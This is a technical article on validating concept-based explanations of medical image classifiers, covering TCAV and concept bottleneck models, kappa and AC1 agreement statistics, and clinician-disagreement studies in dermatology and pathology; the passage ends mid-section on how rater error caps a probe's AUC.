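# Validating Concept-Based Explanations When Clinicians Disagree on the Concept Labels

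## Concept probes and what it means to validate them

Concept-based explanations describe what a medical classifier computes using findings that clinicians already name, such as irregular heartbeats in a recording or a blue-whitish veil over a mole. Researchers usually check these explanations against clinicians' labels for the same recordings or images. Clinicians often disagree about the labels, so it is hard to tell what a successful check has established.

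A dermatology study shows the problem. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) tested a neural network against concepts from dermatology, such as an atypical pigment network. The neural network sorts skin lesions into melanoma, benign moles (melanocytic naevi) and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The RECOD Lab built it as one of seven networks in a system for a 2017 challenge. That system had the best result on melanoma, with an area under the ROC curve of 87.4% (the chance that it ranks a random melanoma above a random lesion of another kind). Lucieri and colleagues wrote that their scores suggest the single network "makes use of disease-related concepts in the correct way".

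The most direct evidence that the classifier relies on an atypical pigment network would come from pairs of images that differ only in the pigment network. If the melanoma output rose whenever a regular grid became an irregular one, the classifier would be relying on that finding. Such pairs are hard to make. Lucieri and colleagues instead fitted small models to the classifier's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another.

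### The 7-point checklist and Derm7pt

A clinical concept is a named finding that clinicians use in diagnosis. One example is the pigment network, a grid of brown lines on a lighter background. Dermatologists look for it through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. According to *Dermoscopic Criteria, Histopathological Correlates and Genetic Findings of Thin Melanoma*, the lines of a typical network have uniform colour and thickness, are usually thinner than the holes between them, and fade out at the edge of the lesion. In an atypical network, the lines vary in thickness and colour, are often thicker than the holes, and may end abruptly.

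The typical form suggests a benign mole and the atypical form suggests melanoma, but only loosely. Atypical networks also occur in Spitz naevi, which are benign, and Lucieri and colleagues note that many dysplastic naevi have them too. A classifier could therefore be good at detecting melanoma without using the network at all.

The 7-point checklist scores seven findings of this kind. An atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil (a structureless bluish patch under a whitish haze) and irregular blood vessels count two points each. Irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, irregular pigmentation and regression structures (scar-like white areas or fine grey-blue dots) count one each. A total of three or more originally indicated melanoma, but a later revision lowered the threshold to one to miss fewer cancers.

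Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues (2018), in *7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets*, presented a classifier for the seven criteria and a public dataset now known as Derm7pt. The dataset has 1,011 cases, nearly all with both an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image, which gives the total of over 2,000 images listed on its home page, *7-point criteria evaluation Database*. Each case has a diagnosis and one label per criterion. The pigment network, for example, is labelled absent, typical or atypical. This is the reference label, which a test treats as correct. Because each case has only one label per criterion, the dataset cannot show how often a second dermatologist would have chosen a different one.

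Researchers still use this vocabulary. *DermoGPT* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a multimodal language model to describe dermoscopic images with the Derm7pt labels.

### From labelled images to a concept activation vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that Lucieri and colleagues adapted. The method centers on the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activation space. An analyst builds a CAV in four steps.

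1. Collect examples. The analyst gathers images that show the concept and a comparison set. Kim and colleagues filled the comparison set with random images. Lucieri and colleagues took images without the concept from the same two datasets, Derm7pt and PH², a set of 200 dermoscopic images. With random photographs for comparison, a model could separate the sets simply by telling skin from everything else.
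2. Record activations. The analyst runs every image through the finished classifier and stores the output of one layer. A convolutional layer of width w, height h and c channels gives a list of w × h × c numbers per image.
3. Fit a linear probe. The probe is a small model that gives each activation a weight and predicts "concept present" when the weighted sum passes a threshold. Geometrically, it places a flat boundary between the two sets of points.
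4. Take the normal vector. The list of weights is itself a vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the side where the concept is present. Scaled to length 1, it is the CAV.

For example, if a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, the fitted probe might predict an atypical network when 3a₁ + 4a₂ exceeds 5. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8).

The probe's accuracy on held-out images measures decodability, which is how well one can predict the concept from the activations. None of the four steps involves the classifier's diagnosis, so a probe could reach perfect accuracy on a layer whose contents the rest of the classifier does not use.

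### The TCAV score

To bring in the diagnosis, Kim and colleagues measure how the class output responds to a small step along the CAV. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, h for the function that turns those activations into the melanoma output (the raw score, before its conversion to a probability), and v for the CAV. The directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where ∇h, the gradient, lists how fast the output rises as each activation rises. A positive S(x) means that a small step towards the concept raises the melanoma output for that image. The TCAV score (from "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's images for which S(x) is positive.

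The table below continues the example with invented gradients for five melanoma images. Its last column replaces the CAV with (0.8, −0.6), an arbitrary direction that represents no concept.

| Melanoma image | Gradient | S along the CAV | S along the arbitrary direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 | −0.2 |
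| 5 | (3, −1) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

For image 1, a step of length 0.1 along the CAV raises the output by about 0.2. For image 2, the same step raises it by 0.02. Both images count equally toward the TCAV score because it depends only on the sign of the change. A TCAV score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the concept accounts for 80% of the model's output.

The arbitrary direction's score of 0.6 might be mistaken for a modest finding, but any set of images, however meaningless, yields a CAV and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images, and test whether the mean score differs from 0.5. Lucieri and colleagues fitted each concept CAV 20 times on different splits of the data, since a refitted probe can point in a different direction. They also trained 50 random CAVs, each on 1,000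 images with randomly assigned labels, and compared the two sets of scores with a t-test at the 5% level. If the 20 concept scores averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the 50 random scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the means would differ by about nine standard errors.

A CAV can pass this test with a mean score close to 0.5. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, a mean of 0.53 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. More important, passing rules out only a direction with no consistent relation to the output. It doesn't show which feature the direction follows. Lucieri and colleagues excluded melanomas and naevi from their random images, while all of their concept images showed one or the other. A CAV that followed some general difference between melanomas and naevi would pass as easily as one that followed the pigment network.

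The make-up of PH² adds to this worry. It contains 80 common naevi, 80 atypical naevi and 40 melanomas. Of these 200 images, 84 are labelled as having a typical network and 116 an atypical one. The counts alone don't determine how much these groups overlap. If most of the 84 typical networks belong to the 80 common naevi, a probe for "atypical network" on PH² is close to a probe for "not a common naevus".

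### Concept bottleneck models

An alternative is to build the concepts into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the image and then computes its diagnosis from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as f(g(x)), where g maps the image to concept values and f maps those values to the diagnosis. They trained such models to grade knee arthritis from x-rays using ten findings, including bone spurs and narrowed joint spaces. The best versions had a root mean square grading error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. A radiologist can also intervene by overwriting the predicted value for "bone spur" and reading off the new grade. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes this kind of correction from editing the raw input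 so that the concept itself appears or disappears.

A bottleneck model's diagnosis depends by construction on the number in its "bone spur" slot, but whether that number tracks bone spurs has to be tested. Koh and colleagues say that interventions mean little when the model predicts its concepts poorly. They add that accuracy on validation images can also mislead, because a model that has learned a spurious correlation may still score well on a skewed set.

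### Label reliability, decodability and reliance

Someone who says that a classifier uses the concept "atypical pigment network" may be making any of three claims. Label reliability means that clinicians give the same image the same concept label. Decodability means that a probe can predict the label from the classifier's activations. Reliance means that changing the concept alone changes the classifier's output.

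Labels can be reliable even when the concept cannot be decoded from a model's activations. If dermatologists agree on every blue-whitish veil in a set of colour images, but a classifier converts each image to greyscale before its first layer, the blue hue never reaches the activations and a probe may well fail. The knee x-rays give a milder example, with measured errors. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to the standard network, the probes' average error on the radiologists' findings was 0.68, against 0.53 to 0.54 for the bottleneck models, so the x-rays contained more information about those findings than the probes recovered. The standard network may still have encoded that information, since a linear probe misses whatever the activations encode in a non-linear form.

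It is just as easy to construct a model in which a concept is decodable but the output does not rely on it. Suppose one unit of a layer responds only to the pigment network, another responds only to the lesion's diameter, and the melanoma output depends only on the diameter unit. A probe on this layer would detect the pigment network perfectly, yet redrawing the pigment network in the image would not change the output. Koh and colleagues describe a related model, the multi-task network, which predicts concepts and diagnosis side by side from shared layers. Overwriting a predicted concept does not affect the diagnosis, because the concept prediction does not feed into it. The diagnosis may still use the same shared activations as the concept prediction, so an accurate concept prediction does not show whether the diagnosis relies on the concept.

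A classifier can rely on a concept even when clinicians label that concept inconsistently. For example, it might respond very consistently to the thickness of the lines in a pigment network while two dermatologists draw the border between "typical" and "atypical" in different places. Researchers who had only the dermatologists' labels would struggle to demonstrate this reliance, and might attribute the failure to the classifier.

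In the melanoma study, the probes' accuracy is evidence about decodability, and the TCAV scores are evidence about reliance. The TCAV evidence is limited because a probe's direction may track something other than the concept it is named after, and a small step along that direction may not match the change inside the classifier when the lesion itself looks different. The survey *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) notes that the accuracies in this study "were not high" but still interprets the TCAV scores as agreement between the network's reasoning and that of specialists. That interpretation is too strong, because a TCAV score measures reliance on a concept only if the direction represents that concept, and this is least certain when the probe predicts the concept poorly.

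### Faithful and plausible explanations

The survey's phrase about agreement with specialists conflates two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They write about software that processes language, but the distinction applies here too. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the classifier computes, and plausible if it matches what a person, here a clinician, expects. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the prediction is right or the explanation is faithful.

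To show that an explanation can be useful without being accurate, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words as the reasons for its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but every highlight would misstate the system's reasons. Similarly, a melanoma classifier that displayed "atypical pigment network" beside its surest outputs could help dermatologists by indicating its confidence, even if the pigment network played no part in those outputs.

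Matching clinicians' expectations shows only that an explanation is plausible, because those expectations do not depend on the classifier. A dermatologist associates melanoma with an atypical pigment network because of training and experience, and so would expect any classifier to use it. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, but one relies on the pigment network and the other on lesion diameter, which happens to correlate with atypical networks in the available images. The explanation "it uses the atypical pigment network" would match the dermatologist's expectation for both classifiers but be true only of the first.

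A match is some evidence that an explanation is faithful, since an accurate classifier may well have picked up the findings that doctors use, but the evidence is often weak. Suppose a classifier that relies on the network would get a high TCAV score 95% of the time, and one that relies on a correlated feature would get one 80% of the time. If someone thought the two equally likely beforehand, a high score should raise their probability that the classifier relies on the network from 50% to about 54%. These figures are invented, but a high score is likely under both hypotheses whenever a concept and a diagnosis occur together in the data. A mismatch is no better as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. In the diabetic retinopathy test of Kim and colleagues, an unexpected score accompanied a real error by the classifier.

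Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality or human-supplied labels. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. An explanation must also describe the model's wrong predictions as accurately as its right ones, but human labels bias the test towards what the model should have done. They add that claims that a model is interpretable by design also need testing, which would apply to concept bottlenecks.

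Concept-based explanations cannot follow this advice fully. "Atypical pigment network" has no meaning apart from how dermatologists use the term, so their labels are needed to define the concept and train the probe. The advice does rule out also using clinicians' opinion as proof that the resulting explanation is true of the classifier. That proof has to come from the classifier's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be faithful everywhere and ask for degrees of faithfulness. For instance, an explanation might hold for large lesions but not for small ones.

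### Measuring agreement between raters

Since clinicians' labels define the concept, the reliability of those labels limits everything built on them. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two raters agree, but raters who guess will also agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected by chance if each rater kept the same label frequencies but assigned labels independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters agree less than chance predicts.

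Two dermatologists, A and B, might label 100 lesions as follows.

| | B: atypical network | B: no atypical network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: atypical network | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| A: no atypical network | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 25 + 55 = 80 lesions, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance they would both say "atypical" in 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 of cases and both say "not atypical" in 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, so pₑ is 0.54. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

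The same 80% agreement can give a much lower kappa when the concept is rare. Suppose that, out of 100 lesions, both dermatologists report a finding in 5, each of them alone reports it in another 10, and neither reports it in the remaining 75. Chance agreement rises to 0.745, because both say "absent" most of the time, and kappa drops to about 0.22. Kappa values for common and rare findings are therefore not directly comparable. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the dermatologists are right, since two who had the same teacher may share the same mistake and agree perfectly.

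Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several raters. It calculates the share of rater pairs that agree on each case, averages this share over all cases, and corrects for chance agreement using the label frequencies pooled across all raters. For example, if three of five raters see the finding and two do not, 4 of the 10 pairs agree. For ordered grades, such as mild, moderate and severe redness, a weighted kappa penalises a two-grade disagreement more heavily than a one-grade disagreement.

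Some studies use a different correction, Gwet's AC, which is less sensitive to how rare a finding is. For the two invented sets of labels above, it gives 0.63 for the common finding and 0.73 for the rare one, whereas kappa ranks them the other way round. *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* uses Gwet's AC and reports good to excellent agreement among expert readers on 14 of 31 dermoscopic features. That result can't be compared with kappa values unless agreement is recomputed using the same measure.

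## Agreement studies: how often clinicians see the same concept

Researchers measure how often clinicians choose the same concept label by having several of them label the same cases independently. Such studies exist for skin lesions, tissue slides and clinical notes. Results for the same finding can differ widely between studies, partly because some images are harder to read and the mix of cases affects kappa.

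### Dermoscopic findings

Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, compared five observers' labels for 22 features in 200 dermoscopic images, 99 of which showed melanomas. One observer had more than ten years of experience with dermoscopy, two had more than five, and two had less than five. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.05 for structureless brown areas to 0.55 for shiny white streaks.

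Agreement was similar across the findings on the 7-point checklist. Kappa was 0.47 for regression structures, 0.45 for streaks, 0.42 for an atypical pigment network, 0.38 for irregular globules, 0.37 for both irregular vessels and irregular blotches, and 0.35 for a blue-whitish veil. Agreement was no higher for the three findings that count double on the checklist (the network, the vessels and the veil). Observers also agreed less on finer distinctions, with a kappa of 0.49 for whether a lesion's structures were asymmetric at all and 0.36 for whether they had zero, one or two axes of asymmetry.

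Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues do not give the raw agreement or say how often the observers reported each finding. The EASY study (Expert Agreement Study on dermoscopY), described by Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, shows why these omissions matter. Twenty experts, each with at least ten years of experience, worked in four groups of five. Each group labelled 62 of the 248 images, and each expert chose from a list of 31 features. The images were meant to be easy to label. Specialists had submitted them as clear examples of particular features, and the final set had eight examples of each feature.

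The table below compares some results from *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, the published EASY study, with those of the five observers. Raw agreement is the share of reader pairs that chose the same label. AC1 is the form of Gwet's AC for unordered categories such as "present" and "absent".

| Finding | Five observers: kappa | EASY: raw agreement | EASY: kappa | EASY: AC1 |
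|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 | 70% | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| Irregular globules | 0.38 | 82% | −0.10 | 0.78 |
| Irregular blotches | 0.37 | 86% | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.35 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 | 43% | −0.15 | −0.14 |

Among the EASY experts, 80% of reader pairs gave the same label for a blue-whitish veil, but kappa was negative, which means less agreement than chance would predict. This happened because, for each feature, the study measured agreement only on images that specialists had submitted as examples of it, so nearly every label was "present". Peppering, a scatter of fine grey-blue dots, had a raw agreement of 92% and a kappa of −0.04. Those figures are consistent with about 96% of the labels being "present". Two readers who assigned "present" at random at that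 rate would also agree 92% of the time, so kappa is near zero despite the high raw agreement.

The EASY figures therefore show whether experts recognise a good example of a feature, but much less about whether they agree that it is absent. A probe needs examples with and without the feature. Structureless brown areas are the only feature that scores poorly on every measure in both studies.

The EASY readers also marked where they saw each feature, on a grid that divided every image into about 1,000 small patches. In the example images for a typical pigment network, all five readers marked 36% of the patches that at least one of them marked. For an atypical network, the figure was 3%. In 92 pairings, an area that one reader marked as an atypical network overlapped heavily with an area that another marked as a typical one. When the researchers merged all the network features into one category,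 agreement on the example images rose to 100%, so the experts all saw a network but disagreed about which kind it was.

Merging also helps across the full set of 248 images, where Kentley and colleagues report a median kappa between pairs of experts of 0.62 for "any network structure", 0.77 for "any vessels" and 0.30 for "any dots". But the merged category discards the distinction that matters for melanoma. A probe for "any network" could have very reliable labels and still not show whether a classifier separates irregular grids from regular ones.

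### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

A study of tissue slides gives enough detail to work through the effect of prevalence, the share of cases that have a feature. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six‐Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, Mahmood, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had three assessors score 102 cases of oral epithelial dysplasia for six features. The condition is an abnormal growth of the lining of the mouth that sometimes turns into cancer. The assessors were to record a feature as present only if it was abundantly visible, and as absent if it was missing, rare or confined to one spot.

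| Feature | "Present" labels, assessors 1 / 2 / 3 | All three agreed | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbous rete pegs | 67% / 66% / 83% | 69% | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Hyperchromatism | 95% / 96% / 95% | 91% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Loss of epithelial cohesion | 48% / 27% / 72% | 47% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Loss of stratification | 69% / 60% / 45% | 63% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Nuclear pleomorphism | 92% / 90% / 78% | 75% | 0.26 | 0.78 |
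| Suprabasal mitoses | 23% / 21% / 91% | 28% | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Hyperchromatism means that cell nuclei stain unusually dark. All three assessors agreed on it in 93 of the 102 cases, yet kappa was only 0.33.

1. Find the observed agreement between pairs. In the 93 unanimous cases, all three pairs of assessors agree. In the other 9, two assessors stand against one, so one pair in three agrees. The average is (93 + 9 × ⅓) / 102 = 0.9412.
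2. Find the prevalence. The assessors gave 292 "present" labels out of 306, so the pooled share π is 0.954.
3. Find the chance agreement. Two assessors who labelled at random with these frequencies would agree with probability π² + (1 − π)² = 0.9127.
4. Correct for chance. Kappa is (0.9412 − 0.9127) / (1 − 0.9127), or about 0.33.

The assessors did better than chance by less than three percentage points, but chance left them fewer than nine points to gain.

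The 0.33 is more than an artefact, though, because the assessors were unanimous on only one of the ten cases that any of them thought lacked hyperchromatism. The published totals also determine how the 14 "absent" labels were spread over those cases. One assessor wrote "absent" in seven cases, two did in two cases, and all three did in one. A researcher training a probe on these slides would have plenty of reliable positive examples but almost no reliable negative ones.

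AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different chance term. For yes/no labels it is

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

which gives 0.0873 for hyperchromatism and an AC1 of (0.9412 − 0.0873) / (1 − 0.0873), or about 0.94. The chance term is the product of two quantities. One is 4π(1 − π), an estimate of how often raters guess, and the other is ½, the probability that a guess happens to match the other rater's label. The estimated rate of guessing is 1 when the labels split evenly and approaches 0 when nearly all the labels are the same. AC1 thus rests on the assumption that lopsided labels come from easy cases and not from guessing.

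Kilem Gwet, the statistician who devised AC1, argued that the probability of chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, according to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*. For yes/no labels, his chance term is at most 0.5, whereas kappa's, when computed from pooled frequencies as above, is at least 0.5.

Gwet's assumption is reasonable for careful raters, but it fails for careless ones. Suppose two raters never look at the slides and each write "present" on a random 95% of them. They will agree on 90.5% of cases. Kappa is 0, as it should be, while AC1 is about 0.90. But kappa can be too low for careful raters when most cases have the feature. Two raters who each make independent errors on 3% of cases get a kappa of 0.88 if half the cases have the feature and 0.59 if 95% do.

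Verbal labels for these numbers add to the confusion. Researchers often follow Landis and Koch in labeling kappas above 0.6 "substantial" and above 0.8 "almost perfect". The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1. The EASY study used the same verbal labels for both statistics, so its "good to excellent" agreement on 14 features depends partly on that choice.

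A low kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the prevalence. Hyperchromatism is an example, because Mahmood and colleagues also list results from their earlier study of 109 cases. In that study, the assessors marked the feature in 54% of cases and all agreed on only 49% of cases, with a kappa of 0.32. The later study has almost the same kappa, even though its assessors nearly always gave the same label.

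### Agreement on a diagnosis without agreement on its criteria

Clinicians can reach the same diagnosis while disagreeing about the findings that support it. In *Concordance in Basal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis*, Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues (2024) asked four dermatologists to label 204 dermoscopic images for basal cell carcinoma and for seven criteria. The abstract gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.990 for the diagnosis, but the results section gives 0.908. The lower figure is probably correct because it nearly equals the average kappa between pairs of dermatologists. Agreement is very high either way, and biopsies confirmed 88 of the 91 carcinomas that the hospital tested.

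Agreement on the criteria was much lower. The table separates the fourth dermatologist from the other three, because that person's labels differed most.

| Criterion | Fleiss' kappa, all four | Pairs among dermatologists 1–3 | Pairs with dermatologist 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching vessels (arborising telangiectasia) | 0.67 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.55 |
| Ulceration | 0.56 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.38–0.48 |
| Blue-grey ovoid nests | 0.56 | 0.45–0.63 | 0.50–0.69 |
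| Multiple blue-grey globules | 0.37 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Maple-leaf areas | 0.28 | 0.35–0.49 | 0.21–0.27 |
| Spoke-wheel areas | 0.26 | 0.20–0.43 | 0.20–0.35 |
| Pigment network (counts against the diagnosis) | 0.14 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.07–0.11 |

Three of the four dermatologists agreed fairly well on the pigment network, but the overall kappa was only 0.14 because the fourth's labels were almost unrelated to theirs. For spoke-wheel areas, where lines radiate from a darker centre, agreement was poor between most pairs. Silva-Clavería and colleagues offer two explanations. The pattern appeared in only 12 to 14 of the 204 images, which lowers kappa. Dermatologists who have already found a clear sign of carcinoma may also stop looking for subtle ones. The second explanation would also account for the high agreement on the diagnosis, because any one of several criteria is enough to reach it.

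Agreement on the diagnosis itself is not always high. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 lesions that had looked suspicious for melanoma. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, but on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas.

Silva-Clavería and colleagues then tested whether the choice of reference label affects a neural network that detects the criteria. They trained the same network twice on 1,230 other images, once with the first dermatologist's labels and once with a consensus of all four dermatologists' labels. They computed the consensus with expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probability that each image shows a criterion and estimating each rater's error rates. Raters who often contradict the others therefore count for less.

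The two versions listed the same criteria in only 55.5% of the test images, and in almost 13% they differed on two or more. They differed most on blue-grey ovoid nests. Of the 180 images covered by the published counts, 28 had nests listed only by the consensus-trained version and 6 only by the other version. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 3 times in 10,000. None of the other six criteria showed a difference at the 5% level, although branching vessels came close (p = 0.066).

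These tests compare the two versions only with each other, so they do not show that either was more accurate. The network detected the criteria with 82% accuracy and the carcinoma with 96.7%, but the study gives no separate figures for each version. Part of the difference between the versions may also be unrelated to the labels. They differed by about 0.61 criteria per image, while the first dermatologist's labels for the test images differed from the consensus by only 0.44. Training can amplify small label differences, but two training runs on identical labels would also differ somewhat, and Silva-Clavería and colleagues do not report a comparison of such runs.

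### Individual raters and pooled labels

Agreement between individual raters can be much lower than agreement between the majority votes of groups. In *The Point of View of a Sentiment* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2024), ten physicians and ten non-physicians labelled 39 sentences from psychiatric notes as negative, neutral or positive towards the patient. Fleiss' kappa was 0.323 for all 20 raters, 0.321 among the physicians and 0.345 among the non-physicians. Cohen's kappa between the two groups' majority votes was 0.673, and the votes matched on 80% of the sentences.

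Pooling should produce this rise. Suppose 65% of all raters would call a sentence negative and the rest would call it neutral. Two raters picked at random give the same label about 55% of the time. Two panels of nine, each voting by majority, give the same label about 72% of the time because individual quirks partly cancel out, even though the raters are no more consistent. A kappa between panels therefore measures how stable a voted label is, not how much the clinicians who will read an explanation agree with each other.

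Voting also does not remove habits that raters share. By vote, the physicians labeled 54% of the sentences neutral and the non-physicians 44%, a difference Valentine and colleagues attribute to physicians' training in clinical language. Sentences with the word "compliant" had the lowest agreement. The tone of a sentence is less clearly defined than a clinical finding, so these kappas do not predict agreement on concepts such as erythema. But the gap between individuals and panels should appear wherever raters are inconsistent.

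### Why clinicians disagree

A kappa doesn't show why raters disagreed, and the remedy depends on the cause. The cause also affects how the labels are distorted. For example, slips occur across all kinds of cases, whereas errors due to poor visibility can depend on other features of the image, such as skin tone.

| Cause | Typical pattern in the labels | Design that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | Raters report a finding at very different rates | Ask for a grade or measurement and compare how raters rank the cases |
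| Vague definitions | Raters give the same area different names | Give some raters a written definition with example images |
| Poor images | Most raters struggle with the same cases | Photograph the same lesions again in better quality |
| Slips | Raters contradict their own earlier labels | Repeat the reading after a delay, in a new order |
| Lack of training | Novices disagree more than experts | Test raters before and after a course, beside a group that takes no course |

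Assessors in the dysplasia study disagreed about suprabasal mitoses (dividing cells above the bottom layer of the lining) almost entirely because they used different thresholds. The first two assessors reported them in 23 and 21 cases, and the third in 93. Only one arrangement fits the published totals: all three assessors marked 20 cases, two marked 4, one marked 69, and none marked 9. So the first two agreed on 98 of the 102 cases, and the third marked every case that either of them marked, plus 69 more. The third assessor probably recorded any visible mitosis, while the others required many. A count of mitoses per slide might have shown that all three saw much the same thing, even though agreement on the feature was very low (AC1 of 0.06).

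Vague definitions are a likely cause of the disagreement over pigment networks in the EASY study, whose readers received no definitions and labelled at their own discretion. They often outlined the same area but gave it different names. Other definitions are clear, but readers can't apply them to some images. Kentley and colleagues point out that a globule is defined as a dot wider than 0.1 mm, which a reader can't judge in a photograph without a scale.

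Repeat readings are the most direct check for slips. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee prostheses, compared each reader's first and second readings as well as the readers with one another. Neither the carcinoma study nor the other studies of skin and tissue features described above report repeat readings. In the carcinoma study, they would have shown whether the fourth dermatologist applied a different but consistent standard to pigment networks or labelled them erratically.

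There is some indirect evidence that slips are not the main cause of disagreement. Kentley and colleagues found that readers took longest on the images where opinion was most evenly divided. If disagreement came mostly from inattention, it should be about as common on images that readers found easy.

Lack of training cannot explain the EASY results, because its readers were experienced. Kentley and colleagues also tested the merged features with less experienced people, the users of a labelling app, only a few of whom were dermatologists. Median kappas ranged from 0.39 for globules to 0.80 for vessels among these users, and from 0.44 for lines to 0.79 for vessels among dermatologists who did the same task. The comparison is somewhat biased in the users' favor, since the app gave them a tutorial and the researchers dropped anyone who scored below 83% on images with known answers. A fairer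 test for concept labels would measure the same people before and after training. *Line-Field Confocal Optical Coherence Tomography* used this design for the diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma with a newer imaging device. Nine participants assessed 40 cases before and after a short course, and the researchers computed Fleiss' kappa for each round.

In some cases clinicians disagree because of the image itself, and neither training nor a better definition will help much. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for such images by training five types of neural network to diagnose skin lesions. All five misclassified the same 823 images; if their errors had been independent, they would have shared about three at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network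 had classified correctly. Fleiss' kappa among the dermatologists was 0.275 on the difficult images and 0.456 on the others. Their diagnoses matched the reference label 29.6% of the time on the difficult images and 66.2% on the others.

Errors in the reference labels are unlikely to explain the gap. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 difficult images, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels. The researchers name image quality as a primary driver, but the dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor. Even if all 18 belonged to the difficult group, they would make up less than a tenth of it. Most of the difficult images may be adequate photographs of lesions whose surface doesn't reveal the diagnosis. New photographs of the same lesions would help distinguish these explanations, since a sharper picture should improve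 agreement only where blur was the problem. The dermatologists also named diagnoses, not concepts, so they may have seen the same pigment network in a difficult image and drawn different conclusions from it.

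## Statistical theory: what rater error does to a probe and its score

Researchers train a probe on clinicians' concept labels and then test it against more labels of the same kind, so rater error affects both steps. Errors in the training labels can change the direction the probe finds, and errors in the test labels lower the score of even a perfect probe. The size of both effects depends on how often raters err and whether their errors correlate with other features of the image.

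### A model of rater error

Suppose that every image either shows an atypical pigment network or doesn't, and that raters sometimes mislabel images. A rater's sensitivity is the share of images with the concept that the rater labels "present". Specificity is the share of images without the concept that the rater labels "absent". Error is class-conditional if these two rates depend on nothing else in the image. It is image-dependent if they also vary with other features of the image, such as skin tone or sharpness.

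The table below shows how a rater with sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9 would label 1,000 images, 200 of which show the concept (a prevalence of 0.2).

| | Labelled "present" | Labelled "absent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Concept absent | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Let a be the share of positive labels that are wrong and b the share of negative labels that are wrong. In the table, a is 80/220, or 0.364, and b is 60/780, or 0.077. The rater wrongly reports the concept in only 10% of the images that lack it, but there are so many of these images that more than a third of the positive labels are wrong.

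A second rater with the same rates and independent errors would agree with the first on 106 "present" and 666 "absent" labels. That is 77.2% agreement, against 65.7% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.34. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues measured a similar kappa of 0.35 for a blue-whitish veil, so the example isn't extreme.

### The AUC ceiling

A probe's AUC (area under the ROC curve) against the true concept, denoted A, is the chance that the probe ranks an image with the concept above one without it. Testing the probe against a rater's labels instead compares an image labelled "present" with one labelled "absent". Either label may be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair.

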